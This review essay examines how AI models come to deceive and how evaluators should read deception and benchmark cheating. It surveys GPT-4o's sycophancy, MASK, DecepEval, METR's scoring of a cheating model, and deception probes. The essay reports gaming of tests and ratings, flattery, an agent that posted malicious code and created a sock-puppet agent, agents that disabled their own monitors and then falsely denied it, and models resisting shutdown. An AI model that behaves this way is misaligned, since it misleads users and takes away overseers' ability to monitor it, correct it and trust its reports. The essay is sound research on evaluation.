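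The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user told the model they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet", and it answered, "That's incredibly powerful." OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

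OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that these ratings can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

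The ratings also misled the people deciding whether to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's automated tests of its behavior generally looked good. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks it is risky to use thumbs-up data as a reward at all.

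Because OpenAI changed several things at once, this was not a controlled experiment, and the company says only that each change may have contributed. It is also unclear how much of the flattery counts as deception, since some users may have believed the praise and others may have seen through it and enjoyed it anyway. A thumbs-up rates only a single answer, in which a compliment may seem harmless, and the pattern becomes obvious only over many conversations.

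Shapira and colleagues isolate the mechanism better. They prove that under weak training pressure, a model becomes more sycophantic if the reward model scores answers that agree with a user's false belief higher on average than answers that correct it. Under stronger pressure, a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can have the same effect, even if corrections score higher on average. In computational experiments, such gaps in scores were common and predicted which way the models' behavior would shift.

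### Would raters reward deception that they recognize?

All this evidence concerns people who were fooled, and raters who recognize deception might mark it down. Wen and colleagues did not show that raters like being deceived. The robot experiments suggest that people dislike it, since those who saw a robot cheat lost far more trust in it than they gained in respect for its intelligence.

However, punishing the deception that raters recognize may make a model's deception harder to recognize rather than make the model honest. For example, the earlier model, whose admitted failures earn 10% approval, might produce both clumsy and subtle bluffs. Suppose raters catch 90% of the clumsy ones and 20% of the subtle ones. If they approve half of the bluffs they miss and none of the ones they catch, clumsy bluffs earn 5% approval and subtle ones earn 40%. Training will then make clumsy bluffs rarer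 and subtle ones more common.

If 90% of the model's bluffs are clumsy at first, raters catch 83% of all its bluffs, which is above the 80% threshold. But the threshold applies only if all bluffs are equally easy to catch. As training shifts the model toward subtle bluffs, the share that raters catch will fall toward 20%. A developer who looks only at the initial 83% might wrongly conclude that training won't reward bluffing.

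The reading experiment is consistent with this explanation. Raters often noticed when the original model gave nonsensical evidence or contradictory arguments, and training made these flaws less common.

Raters may also sometimes reward deception that they recognize. They might give a high score to an impressive trick if their instructions mention only skill, or to well-meant flattery, since kind lies can raise trust between people. These are guesses, because nobody appears to have trained a model on ratings of deception that the raters knew about.

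Researchers could test this by giving the same outputs to two randomly chosen groups of raters and telling one group which outputs are deceptive. They would then train a model on each group's ratings and have experts measure how often each model deceives people. If the model trained on the informed group's ratings deceived people less often, telling raters which outputs are deceptive would have helped. If it deceived them just as often but more subtly, it would mainly have learned what raters look for.

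### Are current models learning to game their grading?

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called RLHF a temporary fix, because it rewards models for getting high scores rather than for really helping people. Christiano helped invent RLHF and co-wrote OpenAI's 2017 announcement about the robot hand. Field writes that models are learning to game the grading as they become more complex. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

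Christiano's main example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a task in the test, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When people obstructed it, the agent hid evidence of what it had done and created a second agent that posed as a user of the software and supported its request.

This is a clear case of an AI agent deceiving people, but it is weak evidence that human ratings taught it to do so. The agent was trying to get past the people who maintained the software, not to please a rater. A reward for completing tasks by any means could have led to the same behavior without any human ratings.

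Christiano also says, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior to what they believe an evaluator wants. A model that can do this could learn to behave differently with careful and careless raters, unlike the robot hand, which used the same trick on everyone.

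No one appears to have published a direct rebuttal as of early December 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, mostly agrees with Christiano and notes that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described the same worries ten years earlier. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, took a more positive view of existing models a year before the lectures. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Hubinger judged most language models of the time "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about later ones. If that was right, training on ratings had not made most models of 2025 broadly untrustworthy, but it could still have made them better at hiding particular mistakes.

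### What can be changed in training?

Developers can replace ratings with automatic checks when a task has a clear right answer. They can run tests on programs and use software to verify each step of a mathematical proof. Shapira and colleagues argue that if such a reward favors bad answers, the problem lies in how the check was specified. The choice of tests mattered in the programming experiment, where rewarding a model for passing the two easiest tests made errors in its programs harder for people to catch, while rewarding it for passing every test improved the programs. But a model may also find ways to cheat on the tests, and most advice and essays can't be checked this way.

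Another option is to ask for ratings later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers, who each had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the shopper had to rely on what it said. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. One who bought a suitable product got a positive score, which was higher the closer the price was to that of the cheapest suitable product.

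Training the chatbot on ratings that shoppers gave right after the conversation raised their satisfaction but pushed their average score below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Liang and colleagues then had shoppers rate the chatbot after learning whether the product met their requirement. Training on these later ratings raised both satisfaction and the average score, and the chatbot admitted that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. A study with real users also found better outcomes and higher satisfaction with chatbots trained on the later ratings.

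Developers can simulate the delay instead of waiting for people to regret a purchase. A separate model predicts the outcome without seeing the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot can't influence the prediction. This works less well if the predictions are poor or the harm takes years to appear.

The simulated shoppers in the same experiment were played by Llama 3.1 70B, a language model much larger than the chatbots it rated. It still rewarded false claims, because it had no access to the product data either. A more capable rater doesn't solve the problem if all its information comes from the deceiver. However, Liang and colleagues had prompted the model to imitate customers, so their results don't show how well an AI rater would do if it could look things up.

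AI systems could also help human raters by splitting a task into parts, writing tests, criticizing an answer or debating it. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had mostly not tested these aids on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here. An aid that finds only obvious mistakes could make subtle bluffs more rewarding by comparison.

Wen and colleagues ran one test of a probe, a small program that looks for signs of bad behavior in a model's internal activity. An earlier probe of this kind had detected faulty code almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on a model that had become misleading through ordinary training. A detector that works on deception that researchers trained in deliberately may therefore miss deception that arises unintentionally.

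Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward for answers that agree with a false belief by just enough to keep training from making the model more sycophantic, while changing the rest of the training as little as possible. In the earlier example, taking 1.4 points off every bluff would keep the bluffing rate at 10%. But the correction doesn't reduce sycophancy below its original level. It also requires a way to recognize the unwanted answers, and if developers could do that reliably for every kind of deception, raters would not be fooled.

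After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI also added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception, even when users seem to like the model. These changes don't remove the incentive from training, but they make it less likely that OpenAI will use the same ratings both to train a model and to approve it.

Christiano expects better graders and fixes for gamed rewards to help for the next few generations of models. But in an interview summarized in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligent system.

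## How should evaluators read a model that has deceived?

An evaluator who catches a language model deceiving someone may think more highly of its ability, as viewers seem to have done with the cheating Battleship robot. Whether that is a mistake depends on how hard the deception was. A model needs skill to keep a false story consistent through hours of questioning, but not to write "all tests passed" without running any tests.

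It also helps to distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its propensity (what it tends to do). A model that deceives on request shows the capability that the deception required, and one that deceives unprompted also shows a propensity.

### Does deceiving people require understanding them?

The argument that a deceiver needs theory of mind also appears in research on language models. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to 1983 research on children.

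Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested ten models, all now old. In the simplest task, a burglar asks the model which of two rooms holds a valuable object, and the prompt gives the model the goal of preventing the theft. GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room 98% of the time. GPT-2 XL, a much weaker model, gave deceptive answers about half the time across all the tasks, the rate expected from guessing.

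In a harder version, the burglar expects the model to name the wrong room, so only the truth will mislead him. GPT-4 told the truth 12% of the time, probably because it treated the problem like the simpler one. On a similar task with labeled boxes, it chose the deceptive option 62% of the time. When Hagendorff added an instruction to think step by step about everyone's intentions, beliefs and knowledge, these scores rose to 70% and 73%, respectively.

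Yet GPT-4 had correctly answered at least 95% of comparable questions about where the other person would look. It could usually predict what a suspicious person would do, but often failed to use that prediction to deceive that person. A model that deceives badly may therefore still be good at reasoning about beliefs.

Across the ten models, success at simple deception correlated with understanding of false beliefs at 0.61 for one kind of task and 0.67 for the other. With so few models, these correlations are close to the threshold for statistical significance. The newer models may also have been better at both deception and understanding false beliefs simply because they were better at most things.

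*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) points out that Hagendorff's prompts supplied the goal and stated who knew what. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 could work out which action would deceive someone, but gives little evidence about whether it would choose to deceive anyone in ordinary use.

Shkolnikov also describes a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and doesn't admit it. This looks like deception, although nothing in the system represents the user's beliefs or favors a false report. OpenAI's simulated robot hand, which only appeared to grasp an object, is a more realistic example.

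An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can reason about beliefs should test that directly. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima, 2025) proposes such tests to help judge whether deceptive behavior is intentional. Aoshima found that reading comprehension had improved more than theory of mind in a series of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

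### Do more capable models deceive more?

If deception were a good sign of capability, stronger models would deceive more often. To test this, researchers have to distinguish lies from mistakes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does so with 1,500 examples, each about a fact the researchers could check.

In one test of honesty, researchers first gave a model a reason to misstate a fact, for instance in a press statement. They then asked about the same fact several times in a neutral way and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. If the statement under pressure contradicted that belief, they counted it as a lie. They measured accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the truth. A model can therefore be accurate but dishonest if it knows the truth and says something else, or honest but inaccurate if it sincerely repeats a common misconception.

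Ten leading models of the time lied on between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. In a separate set of 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Part of the second correlation may come from how the honesty score works, which would make it weaker evidence that lying is a sign of a powerful model. The test counts a model as lying only when it contradicts a consistent belief, so a model with no consistent belief counts as not lying. Suppose a weak model has consistent beliefs on 50% of the examples and a strong one on 90%, and both lie about 40% of what they believe. The weak model then lies on 20% of all examples and the strong one on 36%, although they are equally dishonest about what they believe.

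More recent results show no consistent relationship. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version was routine and the other added something that might encourage deception, such as a penalty for failure, a reward, weak checking or a conflict between goals. The tasks included the relevant facts, so a false report is harder to attribute to ignorance. An AI judge decided whether each run was deceptive.

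The table shows how often four of the models deceived in the versions designed to encourage it:

| Model | Using tools and reporting results | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 64% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 28% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 32% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 81% | 22% | 99% |

Claude Opus 5 is more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5, and it deceived about half as often when reporting tool results but more than twice as often in coding. An evaluator who saw one of these two models deceive, and had to guess which, should guess Haiku if it was reporting tool results and Opus if it was coding.

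Xu and colleagues found similar patterns when they compared all nine models' deception rates with their scores on other benchmarks. More capable models generally deceived less in tool use and slightly more in coding. In the long tasks, most models deceived so often that capability made little visible difference. Models with similar capability scores sometimes deceived at very different rates.

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in a game for four AI agents. Three rooms contain food and the fourth costs points to enter. Only one agent knows which room is bad, and agents score more when they don't have to share food. The instructions never mention deception, and the informed agent can get the highest score without deceiving the others.

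Informed agents behaved deceptively in 73% of runs. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did so every time, and the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 in 59% of runs. But the middle of three OpenAI models had the lowest rate, 6%, and another of the three reached 90%. Casey and colleagues also define deception broadly enough to include keeping quiet about the bad room. Staying silent requires almost no skill, so the rates are a poor measure of how cleverly the models deceive.

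More reasoning doesn't always lead to more deception. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that in scenarios where honesty had a downside, models were more likely to recommend honesty when they reasoned for longer. Hagendorff found that reasoning made GPT-4 more successful at deceiving a suspicious burglar, but the prompt had already set the goal. Reasoning may make a model better at deceiving when its goal requires it and less inclined to deceive when it has a choice.

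Evaluators can infer little about a model's overall ability from the fact that it deceived. But they can reasonably credit it with the particular skills the deception required, if a weaker model could not have produced the same behavior.

### An agent's false denial

Judging whether a model meant to deceive is often harder than judging how much skill it showed. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents at OpenAI that October. One agent turned off some automatic security alerts. Another removed a monitor during a coding job, then told the user that it had not.

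Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, but they interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not rank the incidents among its most severe.

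The false denial has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have lost track of what it had done. It may have been so focused on finishing the job that it reported what a finished job should look like. Or it may have been hiding the change from people who would have reversed it.

These explanations predict different behavior in repeated tests. An agent that loses track of what it did should err in both directions, sometimes saying it removed a monitor that it kept. An overzealous agent should remove other inconvenient parts of a program as readily as monitors. An agent that evades monitoring should remove monitors more often than equally inconvenient parts, and deny it mainly when a denial would help the agent.

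Shkolnikov proposes a similar test for the insider-trading scenario. If the model made the trade, denying it protects the gains, but if it didn't, a false confession brings no benefit. A model that favors the first falsehood much more than the second is probably responding to the benefit of misleading someone. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found some behavior that looked deceptive but wasn't a response to that benefit. But in other tests, what the recipient knew affected which answer the model favored.

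OpenAI says it is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. Until it has results, an outside evaluator can't tell which explanation is right. But none of the explanations gives much reason to raise an estimate of the agent's ability, because an agent that can do the coding job can presumably also remove a component and write a false sentence about it.

### Do researchers read too much intention into models?

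In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute argue that researchers have been too quick to see hidden intentions in models. They compare research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

Those researchers were impressed by anecdotes, such as a chimp called Washoe who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Another researcher, Herb Terrace, recorded and counted every exchange between a chimp called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously cueing Nim's signs. Excitement and funding for the research then collapsed.

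Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in studies of AI. In the widely repeated story that GPT-4 pretended to be blind and hired a worker to solve an online test, a researcher had suggested the hiring service and did the web browsing. In another study, models playing chess against a strong program sometimes tampered with the board. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 did this, since it tried to in 74% of games. However, the study's definition of hacking also included unexpected moves, which could have been bad moves.

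Critics also object to experiments that give a model contradictory instructions inside a menacing story. If a model is told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut down, and it sometimes keeps working, researchers may conclude that it is resisting shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, might be similarly inconsistent without alarming anyone.

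They count a model as deceptive only if it misleads someone with false information while maintaining an accurate representation of the truth. They don't claim scheming is impossible, and they praise some studies for good controls. They argue that the risk is serious enough to deserve better evidence.

No one appears to have published a direct reply, but newer experiments answer some of these criticisms. Xu et al. and Casey et al. both use controls, and they report how often models deceived, so their conclusions don't depend on a few striking transcripts.

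When Casey and colleagues told every agent that one of them knew which room was bad, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal changed the behavior of only one model. Random errors would not explain such a large effect from one sentence about the others' knowledge. The models may have been sensitive to whether the others would suspect them. But the sentence could also have hinted that the game was about sharing information, so the result doesn't prove strategic intent.

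Xu and colleagues also found substantial deception in some routine tasks without added pressure, including 58% of the long ones for Claude Opus 5. These results are harder to attribute to a contrived scenario. But a model is also most likely to lose track of earlier facts in long tasks. Even if the facts were in its instructions, it may no longer have been using them when it wrote a false report.

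People often need to respond to deceptive behavior before they understand its cause. A false report about a missing safety monitor can cause the same harm whether the agent was hiding something or made a mistake. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says that describing models as if they had beliefs is often useful, although those beliefs change easily with context and models readily slip into role-play.

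Summerfield and colleagues consider deception less worrying when the model is only following instructions, because people can tell an obedient model what to do. The October incidents suggest that this control has limits. Even if both agents were trying to follow their instructions, they took them as permission for something OpenAI did not want.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. An evaluator deciding whether to accept a model's next report mainly needs to know how often such reports are false. Predicting what the model will do with new tools and opportunities requires knowing why it deceived, as well as the stronger evidence that Summerfield and colleagues ask for.

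### How cheating changes a score

Evaluators also have to decide how to score a model that cheats on a test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. It detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

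METR measures ability with a 50% time horizon. As eWeek (2026) explains, this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
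| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The choice also affects how models compare. The Decoder reports an earlier estimate of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Sol ranks below it under the standard rule and far above it if cheating counts as success. The estimates are this sensitive partly because only five of the test's 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more, so a few runs can change the result a lot.

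METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and long-term trends to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

To see what each rule assumes, suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It solves 50 properly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30.

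- Counting the cheating as failure gives a score of 50%.
- Counting it as success gives 70%.
- Leaving those runs out gives 50 out of 80, or about 63%.

If the evaluators close the loopholes and rerun the 20 tasks, the model might solve five properly, which would bring its score to 55%. The standard rule put the score slightly too low because it treated the model as unable to solve any of those tasks, while leaving the runs out put it too high by treating the model as equally able on those tasks and the rest. A model that cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard will usually look better if evaluators drop those tasks.

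*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) measures the distortion as the score with a shortcut minus the score on the same tasks without it. In the example, the model passed all 20 tasks by cheating and five of them without cheating, so the difference is 75 percentage points on those tasks and 15 points on the whole test. The rerun is the best of these measures of ability if the evaluators have the resources for it, although a model that finds one loophole may find another in the rerun.

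Finding a loophole in a test can take skill, especially if the test is well protected. But evaluators should measure that skill in a separate test of finding software flaws, because a model that is good at getting around a medical exam may know little medicine.

A test can also be easy to game. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes an auditing program that got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents without solving any tasks.

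### What counts as gaming the test?

A rule for scoring cheating is useful only if evaluators can identify cheating consistently. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, counts an attempt to cheat only if the agent acted on it and its commands make the purpose clear. The agent's written reasoning can support a finding, but the audit never requires it. Models differ greatly in how much reasoning they reveal, so requiring a written admission would make the models that reveal the least look the most honest.

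AI reviewers read every run, and people checked each counted finding by hand. Attempts count even if the agent later reversed them or something blocked them. The benchmark's developers did not count eleven borderline cases but published them so other researchers can apply a stricter or looser rule. The developers record false claims of success separately.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) first separates passes that reflect the ability the task was supposed to test from passes that were unearned. It then divides the unearned passes into those with clear evidence of cheating and those without. The second group matters because a faulty test can give a model a misleadingly high score even when the model has done nothing dishonest.

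Both approaches address part of Summerfield and colleagues' criticism, because an evaluator can correct an unearned score without first deciding what the model intended.

Evaluators should also be cautious when the number of detected incidents falls. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehavior was fairly easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. METR says it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

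Suppose a model deceives in 20% of runs and evaluators catch 90% of these cases, so they observe a rate of 18%. They then test a new version and observe 6%. If they still catch 90%, the true rate has fallen to about 7%. If they now catch only 30%, the true rate is still 20%. Evaluators can't distinguish between these two possibilities from the observed rate alone.

Evaluators can estimate how much deception they catch by mixing in runs they already know to be deceptive. But those runs have to resemble the deception they are worried about, as the failure of Wen and colleagues' probe suggests.

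Concealment can also make a model look weaker than it is, so a low score doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability.

### Keeping ability and honesty apart

Evaluators can handle these problems more easily if they report ability and honesty separately. Suppose an agent repairs a program correctly but claims to have run tests that it never ran. A single pass-or-fail grade would hide either the false report or the successful repair, so it is more informative to pass the repair and fail the report. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) takes this approach, rechecking existing scores against saved records and the grading code. This can catch cases where a model earned a pass but reported its work falsely.

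The ability score should depend on outcomes that someone has checked, not on the model's account of them. This matters most where checking is difficult. When Xu and colleagues tried to encourage deception, models deceived in 37% of software engineering tasks and 74% of medicine and life sciences tasks. Xu and colleagues suggest that executable tests may explain the lower rate in software, although the two kinds of tasks also differ in other ways.

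Evaluators need to test a model's honesty under more than one condition. In the long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of routine versions and in almost all of the versions designed to encourage deception. An evaluator who ran only the routine versions would have thought it was one of the most honest models.

Adding pressure doesn't always make a better test. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of inducements from one to four in tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 59% to 19%, while its refusal rate rose from 24% to 57%. They think the combined inducements made the manipulation more obvious. A model that refuses when the manipulation is obvious may still deceive when a task looks ordinary.

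Evaluators should also record whether they noticed the deception, whether they noticed it before or after judging the model's ability, and whether they took it as deliberate or as an error. As in the robot experiments, people can disagree about this after seeing the same behavior. A high rating may just reflect a false report if the evaluator missed it, but could reflect real skill or admiration for the trick if the evaluator caught it.

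Using several judges can help. Xu and colleagues had five people judge each of 100 runs, and the AI judge's verdict matched their combined verdict 97% of the time. Most of the disagreements involved subtle concealment, to which the AI judge was more sensitive. Its extra detections may have been deception that people missed, or false alarms. Evaluators should therefore re-examine such cases instead of automatically accepting either verdict.

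Where possible, the person who scores a model's ability should not know about its dishonesty. One evaluator can check the finished work while another compares the model's statements with the record. This precaution is based mainly on the Battleship ratings and on Stellar and Willer's experiments, which together suggest that an evaluator's opinion of a model's ability could rise or fall.

MASK, DecepEval and Four Bridges measure what models do, not how learning about a model's deception changes an evaluator's opinion of its ability. To test that, researchers would need to give evaluators identical, independently checked work from a model, tell a randomly chosen half of them that the model had lied about something unrelated, and compare the two groups' ratings of its ability.
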